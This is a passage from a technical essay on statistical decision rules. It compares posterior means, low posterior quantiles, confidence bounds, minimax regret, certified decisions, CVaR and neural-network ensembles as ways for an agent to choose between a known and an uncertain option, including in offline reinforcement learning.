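The third rule rejects estimates above 3 as too good to be true. The fourth switches equally often when the two options are equally good, but has lower regret in both columns. It dominates the third rule, because in this model a higher estimate is always stronger evidence for the new option. (An agent that suspects recording errors behind very high estimates needs a different model.)

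In *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, Karlin and Rubin (1956) proved the general result that, if higher observations always favour higher true values, then for any rule some threshold rule does at least as well. Normal data of known variance and counts of successes both meet this condition. Brown, Cohen and Strawderman (1976), in *A Complete Class Theorem for Strict Monotone Likelihood Ratio With Applications*, constructed a strictly better threshold rule for any rule that lacks the threshold form.

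The posterior quantile and the lower confidence bound both rise with the estimate, so each gives a threshold rule. No threshold rule dominates another, because lowering the threshold reduces the regret from failing to switch but increases the regret from switching wrongly. In the running example, the cutoffs of seven, nine and ten successes are all admissible, and so is the rule based on Hoeffding's bound, which never switches.

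### Why admissible rules are usually Bayesian

A Bayes decision rule for a given prior has the lowest average risk under that prior. Wald's complete class theorem (*Statistical Decision Functions*, 1949) shows that, under certain conditions, an agent can consider only Bayes rules and limits of them, because for any other rule, one of these is at least as good whatever the truth is.

When there are only two possible truths, each rule can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its risks at those truths. An agent can randomise between any two rules, so the achievable points form a convex set, and the admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge. A straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge without cutting into the set. The line's slope gives a pair of prior weights, and the rule at that point minimises the average of the two risks under those weights.

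For the two truths in the table, the greedy rule corresponds to equal weights. The 95% bound corresponds to a prior that gives the new option a 3.6% chance of being better.

With infinitely many truths, the argument needs further conditions. The version in *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) assumes that the set of truths is compact (closed and bounded, if the truth is a single number), that every rule's risk varies continuously with the truth, and that the set of achievable risk functions includes its lower boundary. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) gives a version with a convex loss and a compact set of decisions, and credits Lucien Le Cam with relaxing several of Wald's requirements. In some problems, no rule is admissible, and *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that such problems are not hard to construct. For example, if an agent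 may choose any payoff below 1, a higher payoff is always available.

Limits of Bayes rules matter too, and Kudo studies how they relate to Bayes rules in *Bayes Class and Wald Class*. When the mean of normal data is estimated under squared error, any normal prior pulls the Bayes estimate towards the prior mean, so no normal prior gives the sample mean. The sample mean is the limit of these estimates as the prior becomes more spread out, and it is admissible.

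The sample means become inadmissible when the agent estimates three or more means together and adds up the squared errors. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, credits Brown with showing that this is general. But a better estimator does not necessarily lead to a better choice. When the data on each option are equally precise, the standard improvement pulls all the means towards zero by the same proportion, which normally leaves their ranking unchanged.

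### What the theorem does not justify

*Towards Machine Wald* takes the theorem to imply that non-Bayesian estimators cannot be optimal. *On Experiments* (2025) concludes that "Bayesian algorithms provide all the rules that a sensible decision maker should use". It also states the theorem as an equivalence, which would make every Bayes rule admissible, but that is not true in general. An agent certain that the new option is worth exactly as much as the known one expects no regret from any choice. Every rule is then a Bayes rule for that agent's prior, including the inadmissible rule that switches only between 1 and 3.

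By the theorem, an admissible rule makes the same choices as some Bayesian would, or nearly so. The theorem does not require the agent to hold a prior or compute a posterior. A frequentist can use the 95% bound without believing the prior that would lead a Bayesian to the same threshold.

The theorem also does not support posterior quantiles in particular. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* explains that, for expected regret, the Bayes rule switches when the posterior mean of the new option's advantage is positive. An agent that switches only when a 5% posterior quantile is positive is therefore not using the Bayes rule for its own prior. It makes the same choices as an agent that has a lower prior for that advantage and ranks options by posterior mean.

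### The prior behind a confidence bound

In the normal case, that other agent's prior has a simple formula. Let k be the value of the known option and x̄ the average of n rewards from the new one, each with standard deviation σ. Suppose the prior for the new option's value is normal, with mean m and variance τ². The posterior mean is

( m/τ² + n·x̄/σ² ) / ( 1/τ² + n/σ² ),

which is above k when

x̄ > k + (k − m)·σ²/(nτ²).

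The lower confidence bound, x̄ − zσ/√n, is above k when x̄ > k + zσ/√n. The two conditions are the same if

m = k − zτ²√n/σ.

So at a given sample size, requiring the lower confidence bound to exceed k is the Bayes rule for this prior. The same algebra applies to a credible bound. An agent with a normal prior centred on k that uses the posterior quantile makes the same choices as one that uses the posterior mean but has a prior mean lower by zτ²√(1/τ² + n/σ²). The table gives both shifts for σ = τ = 1 and z = 1.645.

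| Observations | Shift that matches the 95% confidence bound | Shift that matches the 5% posterior quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 16.5 |

A normal prior centred 8.2 standard deviations below k gives the new option about one chance in 10 quadrillion of being better. That chance is absurdly small partly because τ is set to 1. With τ = 0.1, the prior mean for 25 observations is only 0.08 below k, and the new option has a 21% chance of being better, which some people might believe.

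No single normal prior can justify the confidence rule at every sample size. The two rules match only if (k − m)/τ² equals z√n/σ, which grows with the sample size n, but a prior is supposed to be fixed before the data arrive.

### Caution that does not fade

Suppose an agent justifies its 95% bound at 25 observations by its low expectations of the new option, with σ = τ = 1 and a prior mean 8.2 below k. Under the same prior, it should switch at 100 observations once the average is 0.082 above k. This is 0.82 standard errors, equivalent to a 79% bound, whereas the 95% bound requires 0.164. At 10,000 observations, the prior justifies only a 53% bound, so the agent should be almost greedy.

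Both rules are statistically consistent. Their thresholds approach k, and with enough data the agent finds the better option. But caution fades as data accumulate only if it comes from low expectations, not if it comes from a fixed confidence level. Caution also persists when the agent ranks options by a fixed posterior quantile, even though it updates its posterior correctly.

A non-normal prior justifies the 95% bound at every sample size. It is flat on each side of k, with a density about 80 times as high below k as above. This works because changing n only rescales distances from k, and rescaling doesn't change the prior's shape. The prior is improper, so the bound is a Bayes rule only in an extended sense. It is also an odd belief, since k is the value of a different option and there is usually no reason to think the new option's value is so much more likely to be just below k than just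 above it.

An ordinary flat prior gives the same choices if the agent counts losses from wrong switches 80 times as heavily as losses from wrong stays. This explanation is more natural, and the weight is close to the 102 that minimax regret requires. A fixed confidence level is therefore easier to defend as a way of weighting losses than as a belief about the new option.

### Would the agent still follow its rule after seeing the data?

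A rule chosen for its average performance over datasets may recommend an unattractive action for the dataset actually observed. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, call a criterion dynamically consistent if, after seeing the data, the agent still wants to take the action it had planned. A Bayes rule meets this condition if the agent judges actions by its posterior mean. The question is harder to pose for minimax regret, because that criterion evaluates whole plans and doesn't specify how to judge an action once the data are in.

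Lim and Park's answer uses the least favourable prior. They prove that a minimax-regret rule always takes an action that would be best for a Bayesian who started from that prior and updated it on the data. The agent can then ask whether the updated beliefs are reasonable.

In an example that Lim and Park take from Stoye, the least favourable priors fit the data poorly. An experiment assigned trials to two options at random. The first succeeded in 550 of 1,000 trials and the second in 99 of 100. The exact minimax rule picks the first, because its successes exceed its failures by 100, against 98 for the second. Lim and Park show that every least favourable prior here puts all its weight on success rates that differ by about 0.023, whereas the observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of 0.019.

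Lim and Park find milder cases in a Saudi Arabian experiment that told some men how many others supported women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. The minimax rule leads to withholding the information, because the men who didn't sign their wives up outnumber those who did by 16 in the informed group and by only 14 in the uninformed group. A one-sided test favours giving the information (p = 0.041). Lim and Park list 18 such conflicts at the 5% or 10% level. The list shows that the conflict occurs in real data, but because they searched many overlapping subgroups, it doesn't show that the information worked in those subgroups.

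One response is to commit to a rule in advance. Armstrong and colleagues describe an argument by Leonard Savage in which people with different priors agree on a minimax rule before an experiment, because it limits how badly any of them expects to do. Some of them will want to back out once they see the data, so the argument works only if the agreement is binding. A published analysis plan can help to make it so.

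Lim and Park instead change the criterion. Their agent has beliefs about which datasets are likely and, for each dataset, a set of plausible truths. It scores a plan by finding the worst-case payoff over each dataset's set, then averaging over datasets. Each dataset contributes separately to the score, so the best plan takes the best action for each dataset, and the agent has no reason to change its mind after seeing the data.

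Any statistical procedure can supply the sets of plausible values. If the agent treats every value at or above its lower bound as plausible, it switches exactly when the bound exceeds k. This is true of both credible and confidence bounds, so dynamic consistency in this sense does not favour either. It also does not require the sets at 25 and 100 observations to come from one prior, so the confidence rule can satisfy it even though the prior mean shifts.

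Passing an admissibility test does not turn coverage into belief. *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (2026) notes that the agent's belief generally matches coverage only before the agent sees the data or the confidence set.

### Where dominance does rule something out

Admissibility is most useful when another criterion leaves ties. In *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023) study an agent that cares about a quantile of individual outcomes instead of their mean. This quantile describes how outcomes vary between individuals, not uncertainty about the mean. They prove that when outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and there are data on both options, every rule has a worst-case regret of 1 and is therefore minimax.

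This happens because a quantile can jump. Suppose option A always fails and option B fails 9.9% of the time, so the 10% quantile of B's outcomes is a success. An agent that picks A in just 1% of datasets fails 10.8% of the time overall, so its 10% quantile is a failure and its regret is 1. If B's failure rate is closer to 10%, an even smaller chance of picking A is enough to produce the same regret.

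Minimax regret then gives the same score to picking the option with the better record and the one with the worse record. Guggenberger and colleagues warn that a minimax-regret rule may be inadmissible when it is not unique, so an agent should check whether a rule is dominated before adopting it.

In other problems, admissibility rules out nothing. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that every rule is admissible when even unlimited data would not show which option is better, for instance because the study population differs from the target population. Suppose the same distribution of data could arise whether the new option is better or worse. A dominating rule would have to switch at least as often as the original if the new option is better and no more often if it is worse. Since the data have the same distribution either way, it must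 switch exactly as often. With normal data, two rules that switch equally often across a range of such distributions are the same rule.

The measure of loss also affects which rules survive. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* proves that under squared regret, rules that dominate the threshold rules exist if the possible effects are bounded. They divide the population between the two options. If a threshold rule picks the wrong option with probability p, its expected squared regret is p times the squared effect. Now let the agent always give a small share λ of the population the option that the rule rejects. The multiplier becomes

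(1 − p)λ² + p(1 − λ)²,

which is less than p whenever λ is less than 2p. If the effects are bounded, p has a positive minimum, and any λ below twice that minimum improves on the threshold rule at every truth with a non-zero effect.

The improvement can be tiny. If effects are at most three standard errors in either direction, this argument allows a λ of only about three in a million for the 95% bound and about three in a thousand for the greedy rule. Other divided rules can help more. In one example from the paper, where the true advantage is one standard error, the minimax rule for squared regret lowers average squared regret from the greedy rule's 0.159 to 0.113 but raises average regret from 0.159 to 0.209.

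The agent gets this gain only if it can divide the population, for example by randomising each patient separately. Tossing one coin for everybody does not help, because the regret is still all or nothing.

### If the decision must come with a guarantee

The complete class theorem compares rules by expected loss. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) proves a counterpart for agents that must attach a guarantee, called a certificate, to each decision. A certificate is an upper bound on the decision's loss, computed from the data. The bound must hold in at least a stated share of repeated datasets, whatever the truth is.

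An agent can produce a certificate from any confidence set by choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the set and reporting that loss. Andrews and Chen prove that the agent need not consider any other method, because for every certified decision, applying this method to some confidence set gives a certificate that is at least as tight.

To prove this for any decision with a 95% certificate, we can collect all the truths at which the decision's loss would be within the certified bound. This set contains the actual truth whenever the bound holds, so it is a 95% confidence set. The decision's worst-case loss over the set is no higher than the bound, and switching to the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the set cannot raise that loss.

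The theorem assumes that the lowest achievable loss is finite for every truth. If no action attains the smallest worst-case loss, the agent can get arbitrarily close to it. The coverage must hold throughout the statistical model, so the guarantee depends on the model containing the truth. The theorem doesn't determine which confidence set to use. It compares certificates, not actual losses, so an agent can tighten its guarantee and do worse on average.

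A stronger result applies when the unknown is a single number and higher values never increase the loss. Under some technical conditions, if a most accurate lower confidence bound exists, acting on it gives the tightest certificates. In the normal problem with a known option, this means switching when the lower confidence bound exceeds k. This rule is therefore the best one for guaranteeing value, even though its worst-case regret is 4.9 times that of the greedy rule.

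Requiring a guarantee does not by itself make an agent pessimistic, because the result changes if the agent wants to certify regret instead of value. Minimising worst-case regret over the usual two-sided interval gives the greedy rule at every confidence level. For example, if the uncertain option's estimated advantage is one standard error, an agent certifying value at 95% keeps the known option, while one certifying regret switches and reports that its regret is at most 0.96 standard errors.

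Andrews and Chen show that, when there are several options, choosing the one with the highest lower bound gives a certificate at least as tight as choosing the one with the highest estimate and then subtracting a margin based on its standard error. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) uses the highest lower bound to choose a policy, with bounds that hold for all policies at once.

The difference appears in one of Andrews and Chen's applications, which chooses among language models using ratings based on users' votes. In most versions, every method picked the same model. But among non-proprietary models, after an adjustment for price, GLM 5.3 had the highest estimate and a large standard error, while Mimo 2.5 had the highest lower bound. Choosing Mimo 2.5 gave a tighter guarantee.

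How much an agent can certify also depends on what it assumes. Another application is a programme that helped low-income families in the Seattle area move to neighbourhoods with better prospects for children. The certified gain in the children's adult income is 4.0 percentile ranks if families spread evenly over the recommended neighbourhoods, but slightly negative if they cluster as much as the actual participants did and do so in the worst of those neighbourhoods.

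A certificate also protects someone who knows nothing about the analysis behind it. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and a default action has a known loss C. A decision-maker who accepts a recommendation only when its 95% certificate is at most C has an expected loss of at most C + 0.05(1 − C). In the running example, the known option fails 38% of the time, so the expected failure rate is at most 41.1%. This limit is loose for a good analysis; the Clopper–Pearson rule's largest regret from wrongly switching was only 0.0002. It has to be loose because it also covers useless certificates, such as one that is set to 1 in a random 95% of cases and 0 in the rest, whatever the data.

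## Should someone who trusts the posterior use a low quantile of it?

Whether an agent that trusts its posterior should use a low quantile depends on its goal. If it wants the highest average value or the lowest average regret, it should rank options by posterior mean. A low quantile is the right target if the agent must secure a certain level of value, but it can be a bad choice if the agent mainly wants to avoid regret.

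### One posterior, three targets

Suppose a sure option is worth 0 and the value of an uncertain option has a normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The 5% quantile of this posterior is 1 − 1.645 = −0.645, so an agent that ranks options by this quantile takes the sure one.

Comparing the 95% quantiles of regret favors the uncertain option instead. If the agent takes the sure option, its regret is the value of the uncertain option whenever that value is positive, and the 95% quantile of this regret is 1 + 1.645 = 2.645. If the agent takes the uncertain option, it has regret only if that option is worth less than 0, which has a probability of 16%, and the 95% quantile of this regret is 0.645.

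| Target | Sure option | Uncertain option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest posterior mean | 0 | 1 | uncertain |
| Highest 5% quantile of value | 0 | −0.645 | sure |
| Lowest 95% quantile of regret | 2.645 | 0.645 | uncertain |

Ranking by posterior mean also minimises expected regret because, as Petrik and colleagues explain, the expected value of the best option is the same whatever the agent chooses. In the example, expected regret is 1.083 for the sure option and 0.083 for the uncertain one, a gap equal to the difference between their posterior means.

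With two options, one sure and one uncertain, the regret quantile depends on both tails of the posterior. An agent can miss a very good alternative by taking the sure option or get a bad result by taking the uncertain one. If the posterior for the difference between the options is symmetric, the risk of a bad result is the smaller of the two whenever the uncertain option has the higher mean. The low quantile of value doesn't account for the risk of missing a very good alternative.

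### Minimising a high quantile of regret

Petrik and colleagues define the high-confidence regret of a policy π as the smallest ε that satisfies

P( max over a of r(a, θ) − r(π, θ) ≤ ε | D ) ≥ 1 − δ.

r(a, θ) is the mean reward of option a if the unknown parameters are θ. The probability is over the posterior, so this differs from worst-case regret over all possible values of θ. The policy π may be a mixture of options, and r(π, θ) is then the weighted average of their mean rewards.

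They assume that each option has d known features and that its mean reward is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are θ, with a normal posterior. The amount by which the policy falls short of any single option a then also has a normal distribution, with some mean μ_a and standard deviation σ_a. Regret is the largest of these shortfalls, and the largest of several normal variables is not normal, so its quantile has no simple formula. Petrik and colleagues therefore derive two upper bounds on the quantile, both of the form

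max over a of ( μ_a + c·σ_a ).

The first bound divides the permitted error δ among the k options. With equal shares, c is the 1 − δ/k quantile of the standard normal. The second bound uses an ellipsoid that contains θ with posterior probability 1 − δ, so c is the square root of the 1 − δ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. With 50 options and δ = 10%, the first bound has c = 2.88. The second has c = 2.79 if the options share four features, but 7.95 if each option has its own parameter.

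Their algorithm, BRMOB (Bayesian regret minimisation for offline bandits), finds the mixture of options that minimises the smaller of the two bounds. This is a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. The algorithm can then divide δ among the options to tighten the bound for the current mixture, solve for a new mixture, and repeat. It returns the mixture with the lowest bound it has found, along with that bound.

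Mixing helps because it hedges. In the example with one sure and one uncertain option, giving the uncertain option a weight of 87% lowers the 95% regret quantile from 0.645 to 0.56. As with squared regret, this requires that the agent can divide its choice between the options. If it instead picks one option by tossing a weighted coin, the 95% quantile of the regret it incurs rises to 1.43.

### When does penalising uncertainty raise regret?

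Petrik and colleagues argue that penalising uncertainty is inherently unsuitable for minimising Bayesian regret. In their main example, one option is certain to be worth 0. The others have independent normal posteriors, each with standard deviation σ and mean βσ, where β is the number of standard deviations that the pessimistic rule subtracts. Every option has a lower bound of 0, and the pessimistic rule breaks the tie in favour of the sure option, while the greedy rule picks one of the others. They prove that for a large enough β, the pessimistic rule has higher regret than the greedy rule, and the difference grows in proportion to σ.

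With 50 options, direct calculation gives a 90% regret quantile of (β + 2.86)σ for the sure option and 3.65σ for any one of the uncertain options, so the pessimistic choice is worse if the penalty β is above about 0.8. A 90% credible lower bound has β = 1.28, which is too cautious for this target, but a penalty of half a standard deviation would lead to lower high-confidence regret than the greedy rule. When there are many rivals, the best of them will probably be very good, and picking a single uncertain option adds the risk that this one is bad.

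An even mixture of the 49 uncertain options does better than either. Its 90% regret quantile is about 2.8σ, lower than the sure option's for any positive β. Here the agent should reduce its uncertainty by diversifying rather than by avoiding uncertain options.

In experiments on synthetic problems with 5 to 100 options, Petrik and colleagues compare BRMOB with the greedy rule, with a method based on posterior samples, and with FlatOPO, an existing algorithm that ranks options by a credible lower bound. They measure the 90% regret quantile, averaged over 100 runs. BRMOB generally has the lowest regret, especially when the data leave much uncertainty, though it does less well when there are far more options than features. The greedy rule has clearly lower regret than FlatOPO.

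FlatOPO is an extreme example of pessimism, because its formula subtracts 6.8 posterior standard deviations in the problems with four features and 24 in those with 50. Petrik and colleagues also tried other penalties and found none that beat the greedy rule, which is better evidence against pessimism in these problems. But they calculate regret from the same posterior the algorithms use, so the experiments do not test what happens when the posterior is wrong.

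The theoretical comparison needs a similar caveat. With 50 options, 50 features and δ = 10%, the proven upper bound on regret is 48 times higher for FlatOPO than for BRMOB. Petrik and colleagues say that a factor of √d in this gap, about 7, is probably due to their tighter analysis rather than a better algorithm.

### Maximising expected return over learned models

Posterior means are harder to use in long tasks, where the agent searches a huge number of policies and may find one whose estimated value is far too high. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can succeed in such tasks without penalising uncertainty. Its algorithm, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), maximises expected return over an approximate posterior. The policy has a memory, so the agent can learn from what happens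 during use even though it trains on a fixed dataset.

The first example uses two slot-machine arms. The known arm succeeds half the time, and the dataset contains no trials of the other. The agent plays 100 rounds. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, it never tries the new arm. Without a penalty, it tries the new arm briefly and then settles on the arm that seems better. Trying the new arm loses a little reward if that arm is worse and gains much more if it is better.

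Suppose an agent with a uniform prior for the new arm tries it ten times and stays with it only after at least six successes. The agent can expect 60.2 successes in 100 rounds, compared with 50 from the known arm, and the plan still yields 45 if the new arm never succeeds. The 5% posterior quantile of the plan's value is 45.5, so an agent that ranks plans by this quantile stays with the known arm. An agent that can keep learning may even use a high quantile, which *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes as an implicit bonus for exploration.

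For realistic tasks, NEUBAY approximates the posterior with an ensemble of 100 neural networks, each trained separately to predict the next state and reward. It trains the policy on simulated runs and uses a single network for the whole of each run. The estimated value of an action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H·Q,

where the r terms are simulated rewards over H steps and Q is the agent's current estimate of everything after them. Q tends to be too high, because training repeatedly favours actions that the agent overrates. At γ = 0.99, an error in Q is multiplied by 0.90 after 10 steps but by only 0.08 after 256. Long runs therefore reduce this error, although errors in the simulated states can build up.

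NEUBAY stops a run when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, so uncertainty still limits what the agent learns from, although it does not lower the rewards. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 90% quantile of disagreement in the dataset, runs became much shorter and scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets, where the estimated values were far too high. (Random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.) Maximising a posterior mean therefore works only if the agent can estimate that mean without large upward errors.

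### Where conservative methods still do better

Ni and colleagues evaluate NEUBAY on 33 datasets of simulated robot control. It beats the previous best mean score on seven of them, and three of these gains are statistically significant. The best conservative method averages higher on the main group of walking and running tasks (83.6 against 80.1) and much higher on AntMaze, a set of maze-navigation tasks (64.9 against 28.8).

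NEUBAY's performance varies with the quality of the behaviour that produced the data and with how much the data covers. It is among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor behaviour, and on 5 of 7 datasets with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage of possible states and actions. With medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage, it is among the best on only 3 of 15. This fits the two-arm example, where the known arm was mediocre and the agent had something to gain by trying the other one.

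Ni and colleagues also add an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY, which isolates the penalty's effect better than comparing different algorithms does. The table gives average scores, excluding tasks on which NEUBAY scored almost zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
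| Adroit object handling (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze navigation (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Large penalties hurt on average, but some tasks need one. On one dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty of 0.2 raises the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On AntMaze, NEUBAY does much worse than conservative methods, but adding penalties lowers its scores further, so its weakness there is not simply a lack of pessimism.

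This test somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version. They also tuned NEUBAY by its performance in the true environment, which they note is common practice in the field, but an agent with only a fixed dataset could not do this. The scores measure average return, which NEUBAY tries to maximise, so they are little help to an agent that needs to avoid rare bad results. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back the penalty where safety is critical.

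### No uncertainty penalty, but a pull towards the data

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, also maximise expected return over an ensemble. Their algorithm, PSPO, adds a different kind of caution by penalising a policy whose action probabilities depart from those of a reference policy, which represents the behaviour in the data. They call it "pessimism-free" because it doesn't penalise uncertainty directly.

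On 18 datasets of simulated walking and running, PSPO has the best score on 13 and an average of 91.2, compared with 88.2 for the strongest rival. It is not the best on any of the three datasets from random behaviour. A pull towards the recorded behaviour is probably least useful there, since that behaviour is poor. When Lin and colleagues remove the pull, the score falls on all 18 datasets, by 5% to 79%. PSPO's results are therefore evidence that an agent can do without an uncertainty penalty when it has another source of caution, such as this pull.

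The distribution over models also differs from an ordinary posterior. PSPO starts with equal weights on ten trained networks and multiplies each weight by exp(−βF). F measures how badly the network's predictions fit the agent's current value estimates, and β controls how strongly F affects the weights. A network can thus gain weight by matching the agent's estimates, even if those estimates are wrong. On the HalfCheetah tasks, the weighting at the chosen β is equivalent to averaging only one or two networks. Someone who trusts a posterior because it follows from a prior and data would need a separate reason to trust these weights.

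Lin and colleagues report that the returns predicted by the models consistently exceed the policy's actual returns, and they present this as evidence that the method avoids excessive pessimism. The policy can still be good, but the predicted return is not a value the agent is likely to reach.

### When a low quantile is the right target

Petrik and colleagues accept that a lower bound is right if the aim is to secure a high return with high confidence. If the posterior is normal and the agent must pick a single option, the best choice for this aim is the one with the highest credible lower bound. An agent that can mix options may do better. Suppose three independent options each have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Each has a 5% quantile of −0.645, but an equal mixture has a 5% quantile of 0.05, which is better than a sure 0.

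Often the agent only needs to stay above a baseline, such as the performance of an existing treatment. It can then use the quantile as a constraint and choose the option with the highest mean among those that satisfy it. In the original example, if the value must be above −1 with 95% probability, both options pass and the agent should take the uncertain one. If it ranked by the quantile instead, it would give up an expected gain of 1 for protection it doesn't need. If the baseline is 0, the uncertain option fails and the agent has to take the sure one.

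The downside of this protection usually lessens as data accumulate. Wang (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, finds that a risk-averse Bayesian approach tends to underestimate the true value, and that this underestimation grows with risk aversion and shrinks with more data.

Irreversible losses are another reason for caution, but an agent that can quantify them can include them in a posterior mean. Suppose a value below −1 would cause an additional permanent loss L. This has probability 2.3%, so the uncertain option is worth 1 − 0.023L on average and remains the better choice unless L is above 44. A quantile constraint makes more sense when nobody can agree on L, or when the people at risk have set a limit on the probability of the loss. If the agent acts only once, it should also account for the randomness of the outcome, which a posterior for the mean reward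 leaves out.

In practice, people probably use a low quantile most often because they distrust the posterior. However, the quantile depends on the posterior's width, which may also be wrong, as in the example of the duplicated patient records. The greedy rule ignores the width, so this error doesn't affect it. A penalty helps if the posterior means are wrong and the largest errors occur where the stated uncertainty is highest. Whether an ensemble's spread identifies those cases is an empirical question.

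### What lies beyond the cut-off

A quantile ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. Suppose an option is worth 1 with posterior probability 96% and −100 with probability 4%. Its 5% quantile is 1, so an agent ranking by that quantile prefers it to a sure 0. Its mean is −3.04, so the greedy agent, though supposedly less cautious, rejects it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses this problem by averaging over the worst part of the posterior. At the 5% level, the worst 5% of this option's outcomes are the 4% at −100 and another 1% at 1, so the CVaR is −79.8. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore takes the sure option. At the 100% level, CVaR is the posterior mean, so the agent can move gradually between the mean and the worst case by adjusting the level.

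With normal posteriors the difference is small. The 5% CVaR is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, or about the 2% quantile. CVaR is never above the quantile at the same level, so it is also a credible lower bound, though a more cautious one.

CVaR also treats diversification more sensibly. Suppose an agent divides its choice equally between two independent options like the one above. The probability that at least one is disastrous is 7.8%, so the 5% quantile falls from 1 to −49.5, and an agent that ranks by the quantile would put everything on one option instead. The CVaR improves from −79.8 to −51.1 because the two are unlikely to fail together.

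Lin and colleagues mention CVaR as a typical way of making Bayesian reinforcement learning pessimistic. Its main disadvantage is that it depends on the far tail of the posterior, where the data usually have the least influence. If the disaster in the example were worth −1,000 instead of −100, the 5% quantile would still be 1, but the CVaR would fall to about −800. An agent that uses CVaR must therefore justify its estimate of how bad the worst cases are, as well as how likely.

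## Does the spread of a neural network ensemble measure a posterior?

Computing the exact posterior of a large neural network is impractical, so agents that rely on such networks usually use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. The agent treats a value as uncertain where the networks disagree about it. Some modified ensembles reproduce the posterior exactly in simple models, but an ordinary ensemble generally does not. Its spread can depend as much on the networks' size and initial weights as on the amount of data.

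### From several networks to one low estimate

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the data, a process called gradient descent. Repeating the training from different initial weights produces an ensemble. In the standard version, the members have the same architecture, data and training objective. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, describe the intuition that the members' predictions should converge where there are data and differ elsewhere.

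The agent then needs a single low estimate for each action. It can take the mean of the members' estimates and subtract β times their standard deviation, or it can take the lowest estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses the lowest estimate, so the number of members is the only setting that controls pessimism.

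The number of standard deviations subtracted is often much larger than any ordinary confidence level would suggest. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, use it as a tuning parameter and subtract four or eight standard deviations in their main experiments. For a normal posterior, even four would give the 0.003% quantile. In an ensemble of four members, the lowest estimate cannot be more than 1.73 standard deviations below the mean, so these bounds are far below every member's prediction.

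### What level does the lowest member represent?

Suppose for now that the N members are independent draws from the posterior for an action's value. If we take one more draw, each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the lowest, so the new one is lowest with probability 1/(N + 1). The lowest of five members is therefore roughly a 17% quantile, and an agent needs nineteen members to get a 5% quantile.

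This is an average over possible ensembles. The lowest member of any one ensemble has probability 0.95^N of being above the true 5% quantile, because all N draws must be above it.

| Members | Chance that a new draw is below the lowest member | Chance that the lowest member is above the 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 90% |
| 5 | 17% | 77% |
| 10 | 9% | 60% |
| 19 | 5% | 38% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |

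In the running example, the uniform-prior agent switches because only 4.0% of its posterior is below 0.62. If it used the lowest of nineteen posterior draws instead of the exact quantile, its decision would depend on the draws, and it would switch only 46% of the time.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation has a similar problem in small ensembles, because five members give a poor estimate of the spread. With a normal posterior, a new draw falls more than 1.645 of the members' standard deviations below their mean about 12.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The agent would have to subtract 2.6 standard deviations to get 5%.

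### Why trained members are not posterior draws

Without the assumption of independent draws, the spread can be zero even in the simplest possible model, which has a single parameter for the new option's success rate. After nine successes in ten trials, gradient descent on the squared error ends at 0.9 from any starting point. Every member therefore gives the same estimate, and the agent becomes greedy. The posterior under a uniform prior has a standard deviation of 0.10, because it also gives weight to worse fits that could have produced the data, while training finds only the best fit.

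Large networks have many good fits, so the members of an ensemble differ. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* that, if the error has separate local minima, a member's chance of reaching a given minimum equals the chance that its initial weights lie in the region from which training leads there. If 90% of starting points lead to one minimum and 10% to another, 90% of the members end at the first, even if the second fits the data much better. In a posterior, the better fit would have more weight, other things being equal. Wild and colleagues conclude that ordinary ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

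They also show that this can be fixed in theory by including the prior in the training objective and adding random noise of the right size at each step. The members' distribution then converges to the posterior, but only as training time goes to infinity. In practice, a member rarely leaves the first minimum it reaches.

The members may also share errors, because they have the same data and architecture. Suppose each member is a draw from a normal posterior, but any two have a correlation of 0.8. A new independent draw from that posterior then falls below the lowest of five members about 35% of the time, instead of the 17% expected if the members were independent. The agent can't detect this from the ensemble, since shared errors don't make the members disagree.

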